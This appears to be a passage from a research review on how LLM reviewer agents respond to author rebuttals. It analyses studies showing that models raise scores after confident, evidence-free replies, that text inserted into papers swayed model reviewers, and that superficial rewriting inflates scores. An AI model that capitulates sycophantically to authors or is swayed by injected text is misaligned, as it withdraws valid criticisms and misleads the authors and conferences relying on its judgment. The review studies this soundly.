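Louis and colleagues also examined what reviewers and authors wrote to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 listed 44 features of these exchanges, and Gemini checked for them without being shown whether the score had changed, because seeing that a score went up could bias it toward calling the rebuttal convincing. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 23 of the features still predicted score changes with a different model and in a year held out from the first analysis. Most of the 23 describe ways rebuttals fail, so it seems easier to identify a reply that will leave the score unchanged than one that will raise it.

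The exchange between authors and reviewers helped predict which scores would change. In 6,705 cases where the two sides had engaged with each other, a model given only the first reviews ranked a review whose score changed as more likely to change than one whose score stayed the same about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the exchange raised this to 80%.

### A randomised test of anchoring

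Human authors often complain that reviewers ignore good rebuttals. Anchoring, which Jin and colleagues suggested as an explanation in AgentReview, could also explain this complaint. To test for anchoring, Liu and colleagues needed a correction that was clearly an improvement and did not reflect badly on the authors.

The researchers recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, and asked each to review the same invented paper in a 30-minute video call. The paper described a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Its main result was an animated chart in which a rating on a five-point scale climbed from 2.21 to 2.63. Half the participants saw the working animation, while the other half saw only its first frame, in which the rating reached 2.23.

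The review form asked for comments on the animated figures. When participants in the second group said they had seen none, the experimenter acted surprised and asked them to reload the page. The animation then worked, and they could revise their reviews. They believed the study was about new kinds of media in papers and had no reason to blame the authors for a technical fault. If they anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the people who had seen the full chart from the start.

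There was no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 10, the second group's average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91, and the comparison group's was 6.04. The second group's score for how well the evidence supported the conclusions, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the comparison group's 2.35.

The trial does not rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, because scores varied more than they had expected. Reviewers might also be more stubborn when colleagues are watching or authors are arguing with them, and the participants faced neither situation.

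The study's most useful result for simulations may be that only 15 of the 54 people who saw the correction changed their overall score. People who had the right chart from the start scored the paper only half a point higher on average, so most reviewers had little reason to change their scores. A low rate of change is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, in people or in models. The better test is to compare reviewers' scores after a correction with those of a second group given the corrected paper from the start, which is easy to do with reviewer agents.

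### Why conference records cannot show cause

Liu and colleagues assigned the broken chart at random, but in ordinary conference records authors decide for themselves whether to reply. At ICLR 2022, reviewers raised their scores after 17.95% of rebuttals and in 2.82% of the 3,089 cases without one, according to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023). Authors who stay silent have often received reviews so bad that no answer would help, so this sixfold difference can't be attributed to the rebuttals alone.

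*Rebutting Rebuttals*, by Dershowitz and Verma in Communications of the ACM, reanalyzes the ACL 2018 scores by comparing papers with and without a rebuttal. Reviewers changed 8% of their scores on papers without a rebuttal, compared with 13% overall. Among papers with similar first scores, the pattern of increases and decreases did not differ significantly between those with a rebuttal and those without. The paper suggests that about half the changes have causes other than the rebuttal, such as rereading the paper or seeing a colleague's review. The comparison is imperfect, because two papers with the same score can have very different prospects, and fairly few papers lacked a rebuttal.

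Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. By then reviewers could read one another's reviews, but few authors could have written a serious reply.

Even a strong link between a type of rebuttal and a score increase may not mean that the rebuttal caused the increase, because the criticism limits how an author can respond. An author can answer a question about running time with a table, but has no such answer for a reviewer who finds the idea dull, and that reviewer was less likely to raise the score in the first place. The decision to raise a score can also lead a reviewer to join the discussion. In 2025, reviewers joined the discussion in 87% of the cases where they raised a score and 39% of those where they kept it, but some of them may have posted to announce the increase.

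Changes in ranking are also hard to attribute to rebuttals. Nearly 20% of the papers in ICLR's top 30% before the rebuttal dropped out of it afterwards, and Kargaran and colleagues treat this as a rough measure of the rebuttals' influence. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* describes a simulation that produced about as much turnover without any rebuttals. Each simulated review got a final score drawn at random from those of real reviews with the same first score and a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. The simulated reviewers' scores also moved closer together. So neither the turnover nor the convergence shows that reviewers responded to the rebuttals.

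### Why human changes are not a standard of correctness

If discussion usually brought scores closer to a paper's merits, two separate committees should agree more after it than before. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after (1 would be perfect agreement). This gain is tiny, even allowing that the committees may have raised different criticisms and received different answers, which would keep their scores apart to some degree.

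Reviewers also give credit for promised work that never appears. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports on an audit of ICLR 2025 that found authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal. About a quarter of these were missing from the final version, and experiments were among the most common omissions. In the records, a score raised because of such a promise looks the same as any other increase.

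The other ratings on the review form give a further reason for doubt. Of the ICLR reviewers who changed their overall score in 2025, 71% left every other rating unchanged, including soundness and contribution. In Liu and colleagues' trial, where new evidence had certainly prompted the revision, 14 of the 15 people who changed their overall score also changed a more specific one. Busy reviewers may not bother to update the specific ratings, and Liu and colleagues had asked their participants to go over the whole form. But a reviewer who raises the overall score without raising the ratings for soundness, contribution or presentation could easily be making a concession to the authors or to the other reviewers.

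A reviewer agent could therefore raise 23% of its scores and lower 1%, as ICLR's reviewers did, and still raise the wrong ones. If its developers train it to reproduce human score changes, it will learn from reviewers who raised a score because they wanted the discussion to end, as well as from those who did so after checking the new proof.

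## How to tell a justified score change from capitulation

Two reviewer agents can raise their scores equally often for different reasons. One may have checked the authors' answers, while the other gives way to anyone who contradicts it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know which criticisms were right and how each agent would have reacted to a different reply or no reply at all.

### Score changes and withdrawn criticisms

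The simplest measurement is the mean paired score change, which is the average change in a review's score after the rebuttal. Because each review is compared only with itself, it doesn't matter that some reviewers are harsher or some papers better. But increases and decreases cancel out, so a reviewer that raises ten scores by a point and lowers ten others by a point has a mean change of zero, the same as a reviewer that never changes a score. Experimenters should therefore also report the shares of scores raised and lowered.

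Unlike these figures, discrimination depends on whether the authors were right about individual criticisms. It is the rate at which a reviewer withdraws mistaken criticisms minus the rate at which it withdraws valid ones. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that withdraws everything or nothing scores 0. A negative score means the reviewer withdraws valid criticisms at a higher rate than mistaken ones.

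Suppose three reviewers each make 100 criticisms, of which 60 are valid and 40 mistaken, and the authors dispute them all.

| Reviewer | Valid criticisms withdrawn | Mistaken criticisms withdrawn | Total withdrawn | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 60 (83%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 88 | 0.12 |
| B | 9 of 60 (15%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 39 | 0.60 |
| C | 31 of 60 (52%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 39 | −0.32 |

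The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of openness to correction. A withdraws the most criticisms and drops more mistaken ones than B, but it also drops 50 valid ones and keeps only 10, while B keeps 51. B and C both withdraw 39 criticisms, but 30 of B's withdrawals are right and only 8 of C's are.

A hundred criticisms give only a rough estimate. If the criticisms are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.76 for B and about 0 to 0.23 for A, so A's withdrawals may be almost unrelated to the merits. Criticisms of the same paper are usually related, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

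The example also assumes that the replies don't fix any of the paper's flaws. If the authors run a missing experiment and it resolves a criticism, the reviewer should withdraw that criticism even though it was valid. The experimenter then has to count it with the mistaken criticisms or leave it out.

A reviewer may drop a criticism from the second review without withdrawing it. AgentReview's short updated reviews, for instance, may leave some out for lack of space. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer agent that sometimes recorded a paper's error in its working log but omitted it from the final review. It is safer to have the reviewer mark each criticism as kept, weakened or withdrawn, and give a reason.

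The score needs a separate record because it doesn't follow directly from the criticisms. A reviewer could keep every criticism and still raise its score. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. In its own reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 65% of 79 papers as acceptable. When Guo removed the scores and asked the same model, in a fresh session, to rate the papers from its written criticisms alone, it accepted 28%. Hiding the paper explains part of the gap, but on a subset of 22 papers, some of it remained even when the model could read the paper again.

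### Control conditions

To find out why a reviewer changed its mind, an experimenter can take one first review and continue it in several ways.

| What happens after the first review | What the condition helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The reviewer scores again without a rebuttal | The change is random, or the request to reconsider caused it |
| The authors send an empty or off-topic reply | Any reply at all, or mere politeness, moves the score |
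| The authors send an evidence-free rebuttal | Confident contradiction is enough |
| The authors send a correct reply | The reviewer holds firm only because it never changes its mind |
| A fresh reviewer reads the same reply | The change, or the lack of one, comes from having written the first review |

Suppose a reviewer raises its score in 34% of cases after a correct reply, in 30% after a rebuttal with no evidence, and in 9% without any rebuttal. The evidence then accounts for only four of the 34 percentage points.

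For this comparison to work, the correct and evidence-free replies should have the same length and tone. Guo cites Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, as finding that confident phrasing in a paper raises models' review scores. If the correct reply also sounds more confident, the experimenter can't tell whether correctness or confidence persuaded the reviewer.

The experimenter should also test evidence-free rebuttals on valid and mistaken criticisms separately. If a rebuttal simply denies a mistaken criticism, a good reviewer may reread the paper, find its own error and withdraw the criticism. But a bare denial gives no reason to withdraw a valid criticism, so if reviewers withdraw valid criticisms more often after a denial than without a rebuttal, the additional withdrawals are capitulation.

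The fresh reviewer, which is the same model in a new session, reads the paper, the criticism (presented as someone else's) and the reply. If the original reviewer withdraws a criticism that the fresh one would keep, the pressure of being contradicted is a likely cause. If the original reviewer keeps a criticism that the fresh one would drop, it may be anchored to its first judgment. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with people by showing a second group the working chart from the start. A fresh reviewer can't settle who is right, however, because a smooth but empty reply may fool both reviewers.

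### Scores that change without a rebuttal

The University of Auckland study that Voss reported is almost certainly *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), which Guo cites on variation between runs. It collected nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna gave ten identical scores for only a little over 30% of the papers, compared with 56.5% for GPT-6-Sol, the steadiest model. But depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100% of the papers.

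Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, and a rebuttal experiment usually compares only two. Suppose each paper's score can vary only between two neighbouring values. If all papers are equally unsteady, each gets its usual score about 94% of the time, and two independent runs of GPT-6-Sol, the steadiest model, disagree on about 10% of papers. If 56.5% of papers never vary and the rest are equally likely to get either score, two runs disagree on about 22%. Half of these disagreements would be increases, so GPT-6-Sol would raise 5 to 11% of its scores without any rebuttal. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 23% of theirs with a rebuttal.

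Other models' scores vary more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that two reviews of the same paper differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the language model. Vasu and colleagues had each of their models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model as variable as Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100 papers once before a rebuttal and once after it, independently, the mean change would have a margin of error of about 0.34 points, almost as large as the 0.37-point rise among ICLR's human reviewers in 2025.

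Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it can't correct a reviewer that is too generous in every run. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had the older GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts. Stable differences between papers accounted for only about 42% of the variation in single ratings. In a smaller test, they averaged up to five runs and accepted every paper with a rating of at least 6. Agreement with the real outcomes stayed barely above chance regardless of the number of runs.

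Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate either. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of models were more consistent than human committees and concluded that they give a more reliable signal of a paper's quality. But a reviewer that gives every paper the same score is perfectly consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came close in Guo's study, each giving a 2 out of 4 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, chose GPT-6 Astra as its judge partly because it gave 86.5% of submissions the same grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus was slightly more consistent on individual grading criteria. Astra's overall grades were steady partly because it failed every submission on the main requirements, and a submission that fails several criteria still fails if its result on one of them changes.

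A reviewer that gives almost every paper a 2 may not change its score after a good rebuttal because its scale is too coarse. Guo therefore also asked models for each paper's percentile rank among all submissions. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected ICLR 2026 paper, ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra identified the accepted paper about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Their percentiles identified it 66% and 72% of the time, respectively. Asking for a percentile before and after the rebuttal could reveal changes that the rating is too coarse to show.

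The model version also has to stay the same throughout. When Guo reran four models on the main sample, between one and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 moved 95 of 183 randomly chosen submissions from acceptance to rejection, and none the other way. If a company updates its model between the control runs and the rebuttal runs, the effect of the update could be mistaken for a very strong effect of the rebuttal.

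### Decisions and human criticisms as ground truth

To calculate discrimination, the experimenter needs to know which criticisms are valid. Conference decisions are easy to obtain, but they cover whole papers, so an acceptance doesn't show which of a reviewer's complaints were wrong. Area chairs also make these decisions after reading the rebuttal, so a decision may already reflect a reviewer's capitulation.

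Decisions also vary a lot by chance. In an experiment at NeurIPS, two groups reviewed the same papers, and *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) reports that only 43% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

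Models may also have memorized how past papers fared. Given the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author of 27. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it flagged as familiar, compared with about five expected from its usual rates. If a model has memorized that a paper was accepted, a higher score after the rebuttal could look like a response to good arguments. Guo avoided this problem by testing models on papers still under review, and registered the analysis before ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026.

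Some criticisms in human reviews are mistaken. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students check 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. The students judged that 15.2% of the weaknesses were incorrect or rested on a false premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the questions. Because a complaint often mixes true and false premises, a language model first split the longer complaints into stated and unstated premises, and the students judged each premise separately.

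The labelling took 244 hours, and eight models given the same task agreed only moderately with the students. *PaperCritic* (2026) had more success on 226 review points. A model agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other (0.624 and 0.597), though the experts often disagreed.

If 15% of criticisms are mistaken, a set of 100 has 85 valid criticisms and 15 mistaken ones. At the same rates as in the earlier example, Reviewer B would withdraw about 13 of the valid criticisms and 11 of the mistaken ones. Its discrimination would still be 0.60, but more than half of the criticisms it withdrew would be valid. A study should therefore report how many criticisms of each kind it used. An experimenter who wants 40 mistaken criticisms from real reviews would need to collect about 260 in total.

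Human reviews are also incomplete, so a criticism that only a model makes isn't necessarily wrong. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), eight models together missed 33 to 47% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, though some of those criticisms may have been mistaken.

### Planted errors

If the experimenter plants an error in a paper, a criticism of that error is known to be valid. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, for example, Alharbi (2026) changed a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in one place and left the original figure in the results. The models found 12.1% of the planted errors, and 22.2% when one extra sentence in the prompt told them to verify the paper.

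Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. When the models reviewed the unaltered articles, 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun interprets this as a sign that the models raise too many false alarms. That may be true, but the recommendations alone don't show it, because published articles can still have real flaws.

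Low detection rates limit rebuttal experiments, because a reviewer can't withdraw a criticism it never made. If a model finds 17% of 200 flaws, the experimenter has only 34 criticisms to test, probably of the most obvious flaws. The experimenter can instead write the criticisms into the first review, so that every model has to defend the same points. But a model might defend these criticisms less firmly than ones it wrote itself.

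The planted errors should also differ in severity, since withdrawing a complaint about a typo does little harm. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 conference papers. They first used a model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another, and treated a contradiction as more severe the closer it was to one of the paper's main claims. Their own review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and generally a smaller share of those farther away.

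The language model o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. It almost never reported a detection on a sample of unaltered papers, but it recognized only 86.8% of the real detections, so the true detection rates are probably somewhat higher. The same kind of mistake would distort a rebuttal experiment if the judge counted a criticism as withdrawn when the reviewer had only reworded it.

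Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. When people checked 50 of the contradictions, they rated 34% as incoherent with the neighbouring sentences. Teo and colleagues also tried their system on papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors. It raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases, and one that matched it exactly in 16%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which the system wasn't designed for, so the subject may explain part of the drop.

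Criticisms about missing information need separate treatment. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Authors could supply such information in a rebuttal, and the reviewer would often be right to withdraw the criticism.

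Telling a justified score change from capitulation requires both valid and mistaken criticisms, and planted errors provide only the valid ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, using three altered copies of each paper, and counted reviewers' false alarms on a fourth, clean copy. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, so false alarms alone may supply too few mistaken criticisms for a rebuttal experiment.

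The experimenter can avoid this problem by using the same criticism on both copies. Suppose an equation has a minus sign in the clean copy and an incorrect plus sign in the altered copy, and the first review of each copy objects that the sign is wrong. The authors reply to both reviews, with equal confidence, that the sign is correct and follows from the previous line. A reviewer that checks the derivation will withdraw the criticism only for the clean copy. A reviewer that responds only to the authors' confidence will treat both copies alike, so its discrimination will be zero.

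This design works only when the paper itself can settle the dispute. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty and significance because they are harder to quantify, yet authors and reviewers often argue about these qualities. In those disputes, the experimenter still has to rely on experts, who may disagree about whether the reviewer should have given way.

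## What model reviewers do when authors answer back

Experiments on model reviewers seem to give conflicting results on how much a rebuttal matters. When Jin and colleagues removed rebuttals from AgentReview, most decisions stayed the same. In an experiment published in February 2026, two newer models raised the scores of most papers after replies that contained no evidence. In *ReviewerToo*, rebuttals led reviewer agents to accept about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the author agents wrote, which models read it and how scores became decisions. None of the experiments includes all the controls needed to tell whether a reviewer changed a score for good reason or just gave in.

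### AgentReview: a small rise and mostly the same decisions

In AgentReview's baseline, the average rating rose from 5.053 to 5.110 after the rebuttal and discussion. When Jin and colleagues ran the conference without these two phases, its decisions matched the baseline's on 86.14% of the papers. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.668. Jin and colleagues call the effect on decisions "surprisingly minimal".

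The change looks larger when counted in papers. If 86.14% of 523 decisions stayed the same, about 72 changed. Because the area chairs fill a quota, each paper that lost its place made room for another. The overlap between the two lists of accepted papers implies that about 23% of the papers on one list were missing from the other.

It is unclear how many of these changes the rebuttals caused, since some may come from the missing discussion and others may be random. Without a second run of the baseline, the closest substitute is a condition that describes one reviewer as benign. This should change little, because the ordinary reviewers aren't told to be anything else. It changed 13% of the decisions, almost as many as removing the rebuttals did. Describing one reviewer as responsible, which also sounds like a minor change, changed 27%. If small changes to a prompt can have effects this large,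 the effect of the rebuttals could be close to zero.

The runs with and without rebuttals could share their first reviews, but changing the kind of reviewer requires at least one new review. That adds random variation, which lowers agreement with the baseline, so we also can't conclude from these figures that one responsible reviewer matters more than the whole rebuttal phase.

The small rise in ratings is also weak evidence that the rebuttals had little effect on the reviewers, because AgentReview's ratings can stay almost the same while its assessment of a paper changes. Teo and colleagues inserted text into papers to sway model reviewers, and tested AgentReview along with other systems. The text strongly influenced every system's written reviews, but the scores that AgentReview itself produced changed only mildly.

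The author agent may also have given the reviewers little reason to change their assessments, since in the printed example it mostly conceded the criticisms and promised improvements.

### Confident replies without evidence

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested a different kind of reply, one that confidently contradicts the reviewer's criticisms but offers no new evidence. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from the oral, spotlight, poster and rejected categories, and removed anything that identified the authors. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 10, then scored them again after reading an automatically generated rebuttal of this kind.

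Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by 0.42 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48), and GPT 5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). No score fell. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised theirs by only 0.37 on average, after real rebuttals that often included new results.

Wang and colleagues report in the text that 81% of papers gained, but in a figure caption they give 89% of cases across both models. The average rise was 0.53 points, so with either figure, the papers that gained rose by only about 0.6 points each. The replies therefore produced many small increases rather than a few large ones.

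The same paper reports three other attempts to influence the reviewers, none of which raised scores as much. Telling the models that a paper came from a world-leading laboratory added 0.25 points on average. Bolder language did not raise scores. Adding summaries of related work that made the field look promising raised Gemini's scores by 0.16 and had no clear effect on GPT 5.1's.

Wang and colleagues do not describe a control in which the models scored the papers again without a rebuttal, or one in which the authors gave a correct answer. Random variation can't explain the result, because it would have lowered some scores as well. But being asked to reconsider may raise a score whatever the reply contains. In another test, they rewrote papers' main claims in neutral language and had the models review the new versions. Scores changed by only −0.03 and −0.07, and neither change was statistically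 significant. Scoring a paper afresh therefore does not seem to inflate its score, but the models in that test were not reconsidering their own reviews.

Without correct rebuttals, the experiment also cannot measure whether the models can tell correct rebuttals from incorrect ones, and some scores may have risen because the models rightly dropped mistaken criticisms. If that were the main reason, good papers would probably gain more than bad ones, since criticisms of good papers are more likely to be wrong. Yet rejected papers gained as much as those chosen for oral presentation. High scores have less room to rise, which could hide a difference, but the pattern fits better with models responding to the authors' confidence than with models checking their claims.

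### ReviewerToo: more acceptances of good and bad papers

In ReviewerToo, an author agent reads the paper, all the reviews and a summary of related research, then writes one reply to the most serious criticisms. Besides disputing criticisms, it can clear up misunderstandings and propose revisions, such as releasing code or adding experiments. It must cite either the reviewers' claims or the literature. The reviewers may then post a short response. A metareviewer, acting as area chair, checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the related research before recommending a decision. The main results use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for all the agents.

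The test used 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 893. The rest include withdrawn papers and some that ICLR rejected without full review. When the metareviewer combined the opinions of all the reviewer agents, it matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their reviews helped determine the decisions. The sample also made the task easier for both the agents and the humans. Orals and spotlights, the papers ICLR rated most highly, made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample but 16% of those at the conference.

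This accuracy is for the whole system. A separate comparison measured how rebuttals affected three individual reviewers: a theorist, an empiricist who focuses on experiments, and a "pedagogical" reviewer who focuses on clear explanation. Each followed ICLR's reviewing instructions and was tested with and without a rebuttal. Their scores are given as F1, which here combines accuracy on accepted and rejected papers into a number out of 100. Rebuttals lowered F1 for all three, and the pedagogical reviewer's fell from 70.5 to 61.9.

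The error rates in the same table can't be right as labelled. Before the rebuttal, the pedagogical reviewer has a false-positive rate of 45.4% and a false-negative rate of 90.9%, which would mean it wrongly accepted 45.4% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 90.9% of the accepted ones. It would have been right about only 34% of the papers, which is worse than tossing a coin and incompatible with an F1 of 70.5.

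The numbers make sense if the columns actually show the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. On this reading, the pedagogical reviewer gets 70% of the papers right. The paper also reports accuracy directly for some versions of the three reviewers, and this reading matches those figures to within about half a percentage point. It also fits the paper's text, which attributes the lower F1 to more false acceptances. The acceptance rates below are based on this reading.

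| Reviewer | Accepted papers it accepted, before → after rebuttal | Rejected papers it accepted, before → after rebuttal | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 45% → 79% | 9% → 50% | 70.5 → 61.9 |
| Theorist | 74% → 86% | 29% → 54% | 69.9 → 63.8 |
| Empiricist | 44% → 76% | 14% → 52% | 64.8 → 59.7 |

The rebuttals corrected some harsh judgements. Before the rebuttal, the pedagogical reviewer rejected more than half of the papers that ICLR accepted, but afterwards it rejected only 21%. However, its wrong acceptances rose even more, from 9% to 50% of the papers that ICLR rejected. Its overall acceptance rate rose from 26% to 63% of the sample, compared with ICLR's 45%.

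After the rebuttal, the reviewers were more lenient and also worse at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. A stricter cutoff could correct only the leniency. The pedagogical reviewer's acceptance rate was 36 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones before the rebuttal, and 29 points higher afterwards. Leniency alone should have widened this gap, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything has little room to treat good and bad papers differently, and this one had moved closer to accepting half. The same argument applies to the empiricist, whose gap shrank from 30 to 24 points.

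ReviewerToo suggests that the models may be sycophantic, deferring to rebuttals because they take them to be written by real people. Telling some reviewers that a model had written the rebuttal would be an easy way to test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report a second round without a rebuttal, so a general tendency to soften on a second look could explain part of the change. The results contradict the paper's summary, which lists rebuttals among the features essential for closing the gap with human reviewers. Every comparison in the table shows lower F1 with a rebuttal, and a model that judged the quality of the reviews also rated them lower after one.

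### Rebuttals made worse on purpose

A reviewer who pays attention to what a rebuttal contains should give a lower score when the rebuttal is worse. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 508 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024. GPT-4o played the area chair. It read each paper with its human reviews and the authors' rebuttal, then scored the paper from 1 to 10. In some runs, the researchers had altered the rebuttal so that it was hostile, was full of typos and poor formatting, or didn't answer the reviewers' main concerns.

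All three changes raised the average score, by 0.07 to 0.17 points depending on the change and the prompt. Nearly every other edit in the study raised scores too, so these increases don't show that rudeness and evasion in particular help a paper. Exaggerating a paper's claims, removing details of its methods or adding typos to it raised the score by 0.06 to 0.48 points, and adding false criticisms to the reviews raised it by 0.06 to 0.42. Only changing a reviewer's verdict to "strong reject" lowered the average, by as much as 1.65 points.

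Almost any edit has the same effect, probably because of something the edits share. GPT-4o wrote all of them, and the paper suggests that the model may score its own prose higher. To check this, an experimenter would need to have GPT-4o rewrite the rebuttals without making them worse. But this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o scored the edited papers 0.04 to 0.07 points lower than the originals when it reviewed them without seeing any human reviews or rebuttals.

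One example in the paper suggests another cause. GPT-4o identified typos that the researchers had inserted, took the authors' reply as evidence that the typos had been addressed, and raised the score. In another example, it identified the rebuttal as incomplete but did not lower the score. The study therefore suggests that whether the authors had answered the criticisms had little effect on GPT-4o's scores, but it does not show that bad rebuttals persuade models. All the papers had been accepted, so the study also leaves open how GPT-4o would score a weak paper with an evasive rebuttal.

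### Predicting what human reviewers will do

A model that judges rebuttals poorly could still predict how people respond to them, which would make it useful for simulating a conference. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave OpenAI's o3 papers from ICLR 2025, along with a human review, the reviewer's initial score and the authors' rebuttal, and asked it to predict the reviewer's final score. Its predictions were off by 0.76 points on average. Showing it one solved example reduced the error to 0.67, but the error rose again with two or three examples.

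The paper calls this a reasonable baseline but omits the obvious comparison with predicting that no score changes. About three-quarters of ICLR's reviewers kept their scores in 2025, and the average rise was 0.37 points. Allowing for the few reviewers who lowered their scores, predicting no change would have been off by an average of about 0.4 points across the conference. On those figures, o3 would have done better by repeating each reviewer's first score.

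The comparison is rough, because the reported errors fit a test set of only 79 reviews, whose scores may have changed more than usual. The prompt may also have misled the model by describing a 5 as a clear reject, while ICLR describes it as "marginally below the acceptance threshold". Still, the result gives no reason to think o3 could tell which rebuttals had persuaded the human reviewers.

### When a higher score changes a decision

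The same rise in scores can change many decisions or none, depending on how a conference chooses its papers. Suppose ten papers have average scores of 6.4, 6.1, 5.9, 5.8, 5.6, 5.5, 5.2, 5.0, 4.7 and 4.3. One conference accepts the three highest-scoring papers, much as AgentReview does. Another accepts every paper that scores at least 6.

| What the rebuttals do | Conference that accepts the best three | Conference that accepts scores of 6 or more |
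|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts the papers at 6.4, 6.1 and 5.9 | Accepts the papers at 6.4 and 6.1 |
| Raise every score by 0.5 | Accepts the same three papers | Accepts six papers |
| Raise only the 5.5 paper, to 6.0 | Accepts it instead of the 5.9 paper | Accepts it as a third paper |

A uniform rise of half a point, close to what Wang and colleagues found, therefore matters only under the threshold rule, where it lets in every paper that started at 5.5 or higher. This is one reason the results of AgentReview and ReviewerToo seem to conflict. ReviewerToo's reviewers judged each paper separately, so their acceptance rates could more than double, while AgentReview's area chairs would have accepted about a third of the papers however much the reviewers raised their scores.

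A quota gives no protection when only some authors benefit. In the example, the paper at 5.9 loses its place through no fault of its authors. The danger is greater when scores are close together, as in AgentReview, where most papers average between 5 and 5.25. An author who gained half a point there through confidence alone would overtake most of the others.

Uneven gains of this kind are realistic. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated rewriting with only superficial edits raised the overall model score of 36% of papers. Under either rule, authors who use such edits would gain an advantage over those who don't.

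The quota cannot explain everything, because it does not affect the reviewers' ratings. AgentReview's average rating rose by 0.06 points, about a tenth of the rise that Wang and colleagues found. Several differences could account for this. AgentReview used a 2023 version of GPT-4, its reviewers discussed the paper with one another, and its author agent tended to concede. A concession gives a reviewer no obvious reason to raise the score, but a reviewer may believe a reply that says the criticisms are wrong. Finding out which difference matters most would require giving the same model both kinds of reply.

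### Preference training

Developers train many language models by having people compare several answers to the same question, so that the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that both human raters and models trained on their ratings often preferred an agreeable answer to a truthful correction. A reviewer agent trained this way might learn that agreeing with an author is the safe response.

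This is a plausible cause, but a model could also learn to capitulate earlier, from the ordinary text it is first trained on, which contains many conversations where someone backs down after being contradicted. To separate these sources, researchers can give a model the same rebuttals at successive stages of its training, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does. Its rebuttals range from simple disagreement to appeals to authority, detailed justifications and citations.

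That experiment builds on SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues that challenges models after they have answered a question. Wang and colleagues cite its findings that models behaved sycophantically in 58.19% of cases and changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.66%. The first figure makes capitulation look more common than it was, because SycEval also counts changes from a wrong answer to the right one as sycophancy. Those changes occurred in about 44% of cases, and in a review, many of them would be what a rebuttal is meant to achieve.

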